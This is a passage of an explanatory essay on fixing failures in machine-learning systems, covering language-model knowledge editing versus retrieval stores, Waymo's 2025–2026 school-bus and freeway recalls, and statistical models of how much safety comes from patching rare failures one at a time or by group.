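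Research published in 2026 reduced the damage that long series of edits do to a model's general ability. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, traced this damage to a small set of dominant directions in the weights, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. Protecting those directions preserved much of the models' general ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, edited only small groups of components linked to each fact. Their models kept their scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics after 3,000 edits, while models edited with other methods got steadily worse and eventually collapsed. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reported that several methods that still work after long series of edits share a step that rescales each update, and that performance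 collapsed immediately when this step was removed.

Yang and colleagues measured how well edited models express new facts in ordinary use, which a model can do badly even if it still works after thousands of edits. Repeated editing also still damages models. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compared 10,000 edits made one after another with the same number made together on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Editing one after another gave worse results, both on the edited facts and on a test of general language ability. A hospital that edits its model should therefore probably keep the original weights and apply its full list of corrections to them at each revision, rather than edit the already edited model.

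### Retraining, or keeping the guideline outside the model

Retraining can change how a model handles a whole subject, including questions that nobody thought to list. But it is slow and expensive. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that the original data may be private or lost, and that retraining can introduce new errors. The old guideline is also likely to appear in many of the textbooks and articles that the model learned from, and adding the new version doesn't remove the old one from those sources. The hospital would also have to test the retrained model as thoroughly as a new one.

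The hospital could instead keep its guidelines in an external store. When a doctor asks a question, a search program finds the relevant passage and gives it to the model, which answers from it. To revise a guideline, staff replace the document, which also updates its doses and exceptions. Anyone can read the store, and staff can undo a mistake by restoring the old version. The model's weights stay the same, so answers that don't use the revised document don't change.

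Moving the system's knowledge from the model's weights into documents is a rebuild, but the hospital needs to do it only once. Each later revision is a small patch to a document. With weight editing, every revision changes the model, and staff have to check whether it has damaged unrelated answers.

An external store can also fail. The search may return the wrong passage or miss the right one, and the model may repeat the old advice despite the new text because that advice is still in its weights. GRACE, one method that Yang and colleagues tested, illustrates the search problem. It leaves the original weights unchanged and keeps corrections in a separate module, which it consults when a question resembles one it has stored. After 1,000 edits, it had preserved all the unrelated answers tested but gave the corrected answer only about 2 percent of the time, partly because it often failed to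 recognise a question when the test put ordinary instructions before it. GRACE stores numerical adjustments, not readable passages, so its score doesn't predict how a guideline store would perform.

*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) tries to address both problems. Its method, LightEdit, selects the stored knowledge that a question needs and suppresses the model's own conflicting answer. In their comparison, Yang and colleagues excluded methods that supply outside text, though they thought these methods might answer questions better. None of these studies tested a clinical guideline, so the argument for using a knowledge store in a hospital rests mainly on it being easier to inspect and correct.

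Giving the model retrieved passages to answer from makes failures easier to locate. If the model wrongly recommends drug A, staff can look at the passage it received. If the passage was wrong, they correct the search or the document. If it was right, the fault lies in how the model used it. The system can also send a question to a pharmacist when the search finds nothing relevant, whereas an edited model gives no such sign when an edit has failed.

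A document store can hold only what people can write down and look up. The model still relies on its weights to process the passage, identify that the patient is pregnant and apply the right exception. If it often makes mistakes in doing this, replacing the document won't help, and the hospital will have to retrain the model or use a different one.

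## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

Researchers who edit neural networks can test each correction on a fixed set of images or questions. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, corrects its driving software while thousands of its driverless cars carry passengers. In the autumn of 2025, a software release made some of these cars drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo found and corrected the fault in about two months, but its cars kept passing stopped buses.

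An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a stop sign on a hinge, while children get on or off. Other drivers have to stop and wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back.

### The release of 20 August 2025

Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. It described what went wrong in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to the report, the feature did not cause cars to drive past stopped school buses until the software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking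 the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

This was a regression caused by feature interaction, in which two parts of the system each worked as intended but failed in combination. Nobody had edited the feature that made way for buses, just as a programmer could stop an old XCON rule from firing without editing that rule. The new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average. Testing the predictions alone would not have revealed the fault, which lay in how another part of the software used them. Engineers could have caught it only by testing the whole system beside a stopped bus for as long as children take to board.

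The case is also evidence against rebuilding. If the new prediction method completely replaced the old one, Waymo had rebuilt one component, and the rebuild broke something that had worked.

The earliest event that Waymo traced to the interaction happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. On the same day in Atlanta, a robotaxi came out of a side street next to a stopped bus, paused, and drove around its front. It passed close to the children getting off on one side, then the stop arm on the other. A media report of the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation, which it described in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

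### The hotfix and the recall

In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing extended stop arms more often, and found the interaction. On 30 October a safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release. Between 5 and 17 November the company installed an urgent update, or hotfix, in all the affected cars. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying still for a bus with active signals. It also included other, unspecified improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses.

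In December Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

The hotfix addressed a class of interactions, not only the 12 cited cases. If the software calculates that a car is blocking somebody, for whatever reason, that result should no longer override the need to stop for a school bus. But the fix works only when the software recognises that the bus's signals are active, and not when it mistakes the bus for a parked one.

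Austin's school district soon had reason to doubt the fix. It had cameras on all 519 of its buses, and by 20 November they had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars. Michigan Public (2025), citing the district's letter to Waymo, reported that one car drove past a bus "while the student was still in the road". School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that five of the violations came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo told the district that updates were in place. Those five are limited evidence against the hotfix, because the rollout had only begun on 5 November and some of the cars may still have been running the old software.

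The district demanded that Waymo stop operating on school days from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked on NHTSA's behalf whether the company would comply and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo agreed to the recall but refused to suspend its service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

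In early December the district offered to help with testing. It provided a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars. For four hours, district staff did whatever Waymo's staff asked while the cars recorded the buses' lights in various patterns and conditions. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said two or three more violations followed. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations in all.

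### The wrong answer on 12 January

One of these violations had an unusual cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, published preliminary findings on it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Just before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars. Another car passed the bus before the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms and the driver behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

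The software had stopped the car in the right place, but a human assistant told it to go. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't make clear what the assistant could see. Four human drivers had already passed the bus by the time the assistant answered, which could have misled someone watching on a screen.

Remote help is a fallback, but even a small error rate can matter across a large fleet. As an invented example, if cars met 3,000 stopped buses a week and asked for help at 1 in 100 of them, and assistants got 1 answer in 100 wrong, there would be a wrong answer every three or four weeks. A mistaken "yes" makes a passenger wait a minute or so beside a parked bus, while a mistaken "no" can send a car towards a child. Waymo could therefore have set a stricter rule for the answer that releases the car, such as requiring a second assistant to agree.

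### Why the cars kept passing buses

The interaction explains why a car might stop or slow for a bus and then leave too soon, but not why a car would never slow at all. Koopman, who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, makes this objection in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. Koopman watched the published videos and found that many of the cars did not visibly stop or even slow. Hafezizadeh also said that some of them passed without stopping first.

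Weak recognition is the most likely explanation for those cases. The software may have missed the bus, or detected it without registering the lights and the stop arm. Waymo spent an afternoon recording light patterns, which suggests that its engineers suspected the same thing. The question on 12 January also suggests weak recognition, since the car would not have needed to send it if the software had clearly identified the signals. This evidence is indirect, however, because a car can recognise a bus correctly and still fail to stop for some other reason.

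Human error is a separate cause, though weak recognition can obscure it. Each time the software's reading of a bus is uncertain, it sends a question to a human assistant, who may answer wrongly. Better recognition would reduce the number of questions, but it would not make the assistants more accurate on those that remain.

Each cause needs its own repair. Reordering the priorities deals with the interaction. More examples of buses, with different lights and in different weather, may improve recognition. Assistants who give wrong answers need better camera views, training or rules. A driverless car passing a stopped bus looks much the same on video whatever the cause, so a correct fix for one cause can appear to have failed when the others continue.

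Koopman proposes a broader remedy, treating every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off, whatever its lights show. The software would then need to recognise only the bus, which is much larger than its signals. Cars would sometimes wait unnecessarily behind parked buses, and someone would have to decide when each car could proceed. That decision would be less urgent than the one on 12 January, but a careless decision could still undo the benefit.

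### Counting violations

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the remedy was adequate. It has not found that the hotfix failed, but it noted that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing it on 17 November 2025. Reuters reported in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) that NHTSA will also try to establish what caused the later incidents.

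Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes this reply and adds that NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential.

The regulator's finding and the company's reply can both be true, because the number of known violations depends on three things:

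known violations = encounters with stopped buses × share in which the car drives past × share of those that someone records

The period before the fix was short. About nine weeks passed between the August release reaching most of the fleet and the end of the rollout, while the period after it included roughly 35 school weeks. The fleet also grew. In the invented figures below, observers record half of all violations in both periods:

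| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| School weeks | 9 | 35 |
| Encounters per week | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Total encounters | 18,000 | 105,000 |
| Violations per 1,000 encounters | 1 | 0.4 |
| Violations | 18 | 42 |
| Known violations | 9 | 21 |

Here 70 percent of the known violations come after the fix, although the cars have become 60 percent less likely to pass a bus. With other figures, 70 percent of the violations could come after a fix that achieved nothing. NHTSA evidently saw this problem. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus and which software version was running in each incident.

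Austin's figures allow a rough check of Waymo's claim of "material improvement", because the same district counted violations throughout. If nearly all of its first 19 violations came after mid-September, there were about two a week. Five more followed between 20 November and mid-January, or about five weeks excluding school holidays. A fall from about two a week to one fits Waymo's claim, but with numbers this small it could partly be luck.

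The months without citations would be stronger evidence. There were about 20 school weeks from the end of March to early November, so one violation a week would have led to around 20 citations in Austin alone. Having none would be hard to explain by chance, provided that the district's cameras kept running and Waymo's cars were still driving near its buses at school hours. But the statement covers only citations, and a car that passes a stopped bus with no camera and no police officer nearby would not be cited. Many American school buses have no cameras.

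The same difficulty affects comparisons with human drivers. Austin's district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by drivers of all kinds, and five human drivers passed the bus on 12 January. Koopman divides the 24 Waymo violations by a local fleet of about 200 cars and gets 12 percent, against about 1 percent for the area's human drivers. But a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day. If it meets twelve times as many stopped buses as a private car, the two have equal rates of violations per stopped bus.

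His other comparison is harder to answer. About 98 percent of the people ticketed in the first semester did not receive a second ticket. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so the fleet is more like a single driver who kept reoffending after two dozen violations. A good repair reaches every car within days, and no fine can correct human drivers that way, but the August release spread its fault just as widely.

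### Floods and closed freeway lanes

Waymo dealt differently with two other dangers in 2026. It restricted where its cars could go while it worked on the software.

| Recall | Failure | Systems and vehicles | Interim remedy | Final remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Cars slowed but did not stop for flooded, faster roads | Fifth and sixth generation; 3,791 | Keep cars off such roads when flooding is likely | In development in May |
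| June | Cars drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Fifth generation; 3,871 | Restrict freeway driving | Complete on 29 June |
| November | Cars entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | Fifth and sixth generation; 4,488 | Stop freeway driving | In development in late November |

On 20 April, on a road with a 40 mph limit, an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep and drove into it at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo responded the same day with weather-related limits and changes to the cars' maps. These restrictions don't depend on a car recognising deep water, because they use the forecast and the map to keep the car away from it.

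The freeway failures recurred after Waymo first responded to them. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and prepared new software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the new software.

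The June remedy was therefore complete well before the next failures. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports from the federal filing that there were eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, involving both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The sixth-generation system had not been part of the June recall, so its failures can't be attributed to the remedy. But the fifth-generation cars should all have had that remedy or later software. On 6 November Waymo released another update to keep cars away from closed lanes, and within days three more cars drove into lanes that workers had marked off with cones.

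California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country. In *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, Hale (2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes in this second series. Waymo says none caused a collision or an injury.

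A second recall filed on the same day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. A car had followed an officer's directions, then something temporarily hid the officer from view, and there was a collision. Waymo had finished installing an update by 6 November, according to the Reuters report *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* in Claims Journal (2026).

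Keeping cars away from school buses would have been harder than keeping them off freeways. A freeway is a fixed place on a map, and a car can usually take another route. Buses stop on ordinary streets all over a city, and Austin's school district wanted more than eight hours a day free of robotaxis. Koopman suggests narrower limits, such as avoiding scheduled stops around their scheduled times or using the district's bus-tracking system. He also thinks Waymo could have put human safety drivers in cars operating near buses. Buses run late, so a timetable would have missed some encounters, but Waymo could have introduced such limits before anyone knew why the cars were failing.

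### The crash record and two readings of the repairs

Waymo defends its approach by citing its overall safety record. In December 2025 its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that Waymo's cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The comparison is Waymo's own, but if it is roughly right, it is a serious argument against taking the cars off the road for most of the working day, because some passengers would travel with human drivers instead and more pedestrians might be hurt.

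The crash record is weak evidence of safety around school buses, though. Most illegal passes end without a collision because no child is in the way, so a fleet could illegally pass stopped buses every week for years without visibly affecting its crash rate. The record also covers many versions of the software. Koopman points out that Waymo's cars drove most of their first 100 million miles on earlier versions, and the August release made the cars worse at a task than they had been before.

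Koopman thinks a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation. Waymo's argument depends on average safety across all situations. A city could accept that argument and still insist on limits near school buses, because such narrow limits would give up little of the overall safety benefit.

On the more favourable reading, repairs are improving Waymo's system. The company's engineers traced the bus fault within weeks and corrected it across the fleet, and after further work the citations stopped. When the cars do something dangerous, the company finds out why, and that behaviour becomes rarer. Some failures are a necessary part of learning about situations that nobody had foreseen.

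The less favourable reading is that Waymo keeps correcting symptoms of a deeper fault. Three of its filings describe similar decisions. At school buses, the software prioritised clearing the way over waiting. In the Bay Area, it prioritised avoiding other hazards over staying out of a construction zone, though it may also have failed to recognise the zone. On the flooded road, it detected the water and drove on more slowly. If the fault lies in how the software weighs reasons to stop against reasons to go, fixing one situation at a time will leave many others uncorrected. But the resemblance may be superficial, since almost any driving mistake involves giving one aim too much weight.

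The evidence supports the first reading for school buses, provided that Waymo's statement about citations is complete, although the repair took most of a school year. It supports the second reading for freeways, where the failures returned about three months after Waymo finished a remedy. A newer design has not clearly solved the freeway problem, since the sixth-generation system was also involved in the closed-lane incidents.

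## How much safety comes from fixing failures as they appear

Waymo could trace its school-bus fault within weeks because its cars came across stopped buses often. The safety a company gains by fixing failures as they appear depends on how many other kinds of failure exist and how rare each one is.

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary self-driving systems that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles on average. Engineers test each system for a billion miles and fix every failure they see.

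One system has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. In a billion-mile test, each kind should appear about ten times. The chance of missing a given kind is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so the engineers will almost certainly find all 100. The other system has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. A given kind has only a 1 percent chance of appearing in the same test, so the engineers fix about 1,000 kinds and leave 99,000. The system then meets a surprise once per 1.01 million miles, compared with once per million before the test.

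Engineers can't tell which system they have from its initial failure rate, but they can tell from how often failures repeat. Suppose they record failures for a billion miles without fixing any. Both systems produce about 1,000. In the system with 100 kinds of failure, each kind turns up about ten times, while in the system with 100,000 kinds, only about five of the 1,000 failures repeat an earlier one. A team whose failure reports hardly ever repeat should assume that most of the danger lies in kinds of failure it hasn't seen.

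Koopman calls the second pattern a heavy tail, and in 2018 he suggested, with a question mark, that real roads follow it. He is more confident in a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where he expects self-driving cars to face huge numbers of rare events whose combined risk is too large to ignore. He gives no measured distribution, so the 100,000 kinds remain an illustration.

### Falling returns in ordinary software

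*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data that Adams published in 1984 on conventional software in large computer systems. About a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Adams found that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a relatively small number of faults, which showed up often and early. Fixes could also introduce new faults. For software that had already been in use for some hundreds of months, Adams thought the typical user should usually wait for a remaining fault to cause trouble before fixing it. Waiting is sensible when a fault would only force a restart, but much less sensible in safety-critical use, where it could cause an overdose.

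Littlewood and Strigini give an example of reliability improving more slowly as testing continues. After 40 failures in a command-and-control program, testers had run it for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, they had run it for 74,364 units, and the estimate was 1,054. Testing the program for nearly 12 times as long had made it about 3.6 times as reliable.

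A simple formula limits how bad the remaining failure rate can be. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, start with a fault that causes λ failures per mile. It stays hidden for t miles with probability e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the later failure rate is λe^(−λt). This is largest when λ = 1/t. More frequent faults have probably appeared by then, and rarer ones add little. Adding up the worst case for N faults gives:

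failure rate after t miles ≤ N ÷ (2.718 × t)

With 100 faults and a billion miles of testing, the system will fail at most once per 27 million miles on average, however common or rare each fault was. With 100,000 faults, the limit is one failure per 27,000 miles. Koopman's second system already failed far less often than that before testing began, so its engineers can take no reassurance from the formula.

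Bishop and Bloomfield assume that engineers correct each fault at its first failure and that the system keeps meeting the same mix of inputs. In their analysis, the limit triples if engineers need to see a fault three times before they can correct it. A bad fix that adds a new fault has little effect on the limit in the long run, though the new fault could be very dangerous at first.

### Fixing one failure or a whole group

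If many kinds of unexpected failure share a cause, engineers need not encounter each kind before fixing it. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a position paper mostly from the chipmaker NVIDIA, calculates how much fixing a whole class of failures at once could save.

In their model, a system fails in M scenarios. Each round it meets one of them at random. If engineers haven't yet fixed that scenario, they try to, and succeed with probability pR. When s scenarios remain unfixed, the chance of meeting one and fixing it is (s/M) × pR, so the average wait for the next success is M/(s × pR) rounds. Adding up these waits from s = M down to s = 1 gives:

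average rounds, one scenario at a time = (M/pR) × H(M)

H(M) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, because someone collecting a set of cards from random packets spends much of the time waiting for the last few.

Now suppose that the scenarios fall into K equal groups, and that engineers who see one failure try to fix its whole group, with probability pP of success. The same reasoning gives:

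average rounds, one group at a time = (K/pP) × H(K)

Suppose 1,000 scenarios fall into 100 groups. A fix for one scenario works half the time, and a fix for a whole group works one time in ten. H(1000) is about 7.49 and H(100) is about 5.19, so fixing scenarios one at a time takes about 14,970 rounds, and fixing them by group takes about 5,190. Fixing them one at a time takes about 1,390 rounds for the first 500 scenarios and about 5,860 for the last ten.

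Group fixes need fewer rounds when (K/pP) × H(K) is less than (M/pR) × H(M), which rearranges to:

pP/pR > K × H(K) ÷ (M × H(M))

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.069. Since pR is 0.5, group fixes are faster if they work more than about 3.5 percent of the time. If each group contains only two scenarios, they have to work about 23 percent of the time. At the original 10 percent success rate, fixing 500 such pairs would take about 34,000 rounds, more than twice as long as fixing the scenarios one at a time.

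Counting rounds until the last fix exaggerates the safety benefit of group fixes. The last ten scenarios take a long time to find because they seldom occur, and together they account for only 1 percent of the original risk. Removing 99 percent of the risk takes about 9,210 rounds with single fixes and 4,610 with group fixes, so group fixes are twice as fast by this measure, compared with almost three times as fast when counting to the last fix. They also halve the number of failures along the way, from about 2,000 to 1,000. If each attempt at a group fix costs more than twice as much as a single patch, the group approach is safer but more expensive.

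Chang and colleagues also count the backlog of failures that engineers have seen but not yet fixed. In the example, it peaks at similar levels, about 250 scenarios with single fixes and 230 with group fixes. But by round 5,000, about 75 known failures remain with single fixes and 7 with group fixes.

Grouping matters most when the tail is heavy. Suppose that Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise fall into 1,000 groups of 100, so that each group produces a failure once per billion miles. After a billion miles of testing:

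| Engineers' response to each failure | Risk removed | Miles per surprise afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fix that kind only, always successfully | 1% | 1.01 million |
| Try to fix the whole group, succeeding 1 time in 10 | 10% | 1.1 million |
| Fix the whole group, always successfully | 63% | 2.7 million |

Even perfect group fixes leave more than a third of the risk, because many groups never produce a failure during the test.

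### Finding the right group

Chang and colleagues illustrate the argument with two Tesla failures. In 2023 a Tesla crashed fatally into a parked fire engine that had its lights on. They infer from the lack of later reports that Tesla "likely" patched this scenario. In 2025 a Tesla failed to stop for a stopped school bus. They argue that Tesla would have prevented this second failure if it had traced the earlier crash to a general failure to stop for public service vehicles with people nearby.

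The example is weaker than it sounds. The evidence doesn't show what Tesla changed after the crash. The school-bus event was a test in which the car knocked down child-sized dummies. According to the headlines of the news reports the paper cites, the car in the 2023 crash was using Autopilot and the car in the 2025 test was using FSD, a different Tesla product.

The example also shows how hard it is to choose a group. Chang and colleagues break down a failure to stop for a fire engine at night into several factors, including yielding to public service vehicles, caution around flashing lights and driving in poor visibility. An engineer who blamed poor visibility could have made a good class-level fix that didn't help with a school bus in daylight. In the model, every scenario belongs to exactly one group and the engineers always know which. Chang and colleagues want to derive the groups from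 written requirements, such as driving handbooks, but they say that finding the factors and matching failures to them are open problems.

They also assume that the system meets every scenario equally often. Adams's data show that real faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures, so the first few patches may remove far more risk than the model predicts. An opponent who looks for weaknesses can make even the rarest failure common. The model also leaves out regressions. If each successful fix has a 50 percent chance of creating one new failure, engineers need twice as many successful fixes to finish. Chang and colleagues point out that fewer rounds of retraining mean fewer chances for a regression. However, each broad fix changes more of the system's behaviour and may break more.

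They accept that fixing failures one at a time is enough when the possible failures are few enough to list, when they have little in common, or when fixing them in groups is far harder. They also accept that an urgent failure needs an immediate, targeted patch. A company can install that patch and look for the wider cause afterwards.

### Confirming that a rare failure has gone

A failure that used to appear once a year may stay away for months whether or not the fix worked. If the system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence:

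upper limit on p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean passes by stopped buses, engineers can say that the failure rate is probably below 1 percent in conditions like those they tested. For a failure that occurs once per 100 million miles, they need 300 million clean miles to show that it has become any rarer. That would take almost three years at the two million miles a week that Waymo's fleet was driving in late 2025. Koopman recommends testing for three to ten times the average distance between mishaps, which means up to a billion miles for a critical mishap that occurs once per 100 million miles.

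Targets in safety-critical work can be even stricter. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies study, as wanting an error rate of one in a billion. He said machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy. Showing that a system meets his target by testing alone would take three billion trials without an error.

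Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different route. They calculate what someone with no prior opinion about a program should believe after it runs for a time t₀ without failing:

chance of no failure for a further time t = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. A higher estimate needs good reasons, from outside the test, to trust the design.

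Engineers can confirm a fix for a known failure much faster by recreating the failure on purpose, for example by putting a bus in front of the car 300 times in a week. These tests don't show that the fix left everything else intact. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the harm from a bad fix is "unbounded", and they see no way to gain confidence in the changed program except by running it for a long time.

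Strictly, evidence of reliability has to be gathered again for every release. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the testing behind a reliability claim to use the software version that the claim covers. However, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes statistical methods that count safe operation before a change as evidence for the new version, assuming the change was an improvement. That assumption is easier to defend for a small patch than for a rebuild, which shares less with the earlier version.

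### Bigger fleets, simulation and generalisation

A larger fleet encounters rare events sooner, as supporters of patching can point out, but it doesn't reduce the number of failures along the way. Removing 99 percent of the risk from Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise takes about 460 billion miles of driving. A fleet covering two million miles a week would need about 4,400 years to drive that far, while a fleet a thousand times larger would need less than five. Either fleet would encounter about 99,000 dangerous surprises, one for each kind that its engineers fix.

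The argument for learning from surprises is stronger because most of them do no harm. If one in 100 leads to an injury, and engineers fix each kind of surprise the first time it appears, the 99,000 surprises cause about 990 injuries. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes a safety argument of this sort, in which a company watches aggressively for near misses and responds before a similar case causes a loss. The paper adds that such an argument has to deal with rare cases that occur together. The first ice of the winter could expose every car in a city to the same unsolved problem on the same morning, before anyone can learn from the first near miss.

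The company also has to notice near misses. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stay two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps aside, and the car records that it kept its distance. To recognise the near miss, the software has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

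Developers can use simulation to create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation tests only what somebody has thought of. Newer programs partly address this by searching for failures. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, describes one called AdvSim. It takes a recorded drive, changes how nearby vehicles move, simulates what the car's laser sensor would detect, and keeps the changes that cause the worst result. Collisions rose by 376 percent. After researchers retrained the driving system with these cases added, it still collided in 17.7 percent of cases, though Dietterich notes that such scenarios are much more dangerous than normal driving. AdvSim can find combinations of movements that nobody had listed, but not kinds of vehicle that its designers left out.

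Simulation also helps confirm a fix. Dietterich recommends importance sampling, in which engineers simulate dangerous conditions far more often than they occur and then correct for the difference. Suppose a car meets an icy bridge on one trip in a million. If it crosses 3,000 simulated icy bridges without failing, its failure rate there is probably below 1 in 1,000. The rate of icy-bridge failures over all trips is then below 1 in a billion. Showing this with ordinary trips would take three billion of them. The estimate is reliable only if the simulated ice is realistic and the figure for how often cars meet icy bridges is accurate.

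A learned system may also do some of the grouping itself, since retraining it on one overturned lorry may improve its response to other large obstacles. When Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a collision-avoidance network, the repair also corrected most of the violations they had not used in making it. Chang and colleagues allow for this effect by treating a learned system as having fewer groups to fix. But nobody can rely on it. Koopman warns that retraining may fail to fix even the case it was aimed at, and cites Waymo's trouble with school buses. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network learns to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions, but calls this speculation.

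### Recognising a surprise and handing over

A system doesn't need to handle every surprise correctly if it can recognise one and switch to a fallback. Koopman made this point in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, where he doubted that a "drive/fail/fix" process could ever make a car safe enough in a heavy-tailed world. The remaining risk depends on two things:

remaining risk = original risk × (1 − share of surprises recognised × share of those handled safely)

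If a car recognises 90 percent of surprises and the fallback handles 95 percent of those safely, one surprise per million miles becomes one unhandled surprise per 6.9 million miles. This improvement doesn't depend on how many kinds of surprise there are. In the system with 100,000 kinds, the fallback reduces unhandled surprises far more than fixing one kind at a time over a billion miles would.

The hard part is recognising that an input is new. A common method measures how far the input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. Dietterich describes an experiment in which a network trained on six classes of image was shown four new ones. Most of the new images stayed near the centre of the representation, away from the clusters of familiar images. Others landed inside those clusters, where no distance measure could pick them out, because the network had learned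 only the features it needed to tell its six classes apart. Training on much broader data should help, but Dietterich says that no method can guarantee that it will detect every new kind of input.

Some surprises come from familiar objects in a combination that changes what a car should do. Koopman describes a person with a hand on a pole that carries a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then drive on when the way is clear. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round.

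Engineers can avoid part of this problem by checking the car's actions instead of whether its surroundings are new. In Koopman's "doer/checker" design, a learned component proposes an action and a simpler, conventional program blocks any action outside a safe range, such as driving too fast. The checker can be small enough to test thoroughly. But if it relies on the same faulty perception, it won't stop the car from hitting a pedestrian the sensors missed.

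Koopman argues that robotaxi companies adopted remote assistance because they could not train their cars for every rare case, and that without it robotaxis are not viable for general use, except under very tight limits. For remote assistance to work, he says, the car must detect when it needs help, the assistant must understand the scene and have enough time and control to resolve the problem, and the assistant's own mistakes must be rare enough. He traces essentially every robotaxi incident in the news to a failure of one of these conditions. That claim is close to true by definition, since any mistake a car makes alone counts as a failure to ask for help.

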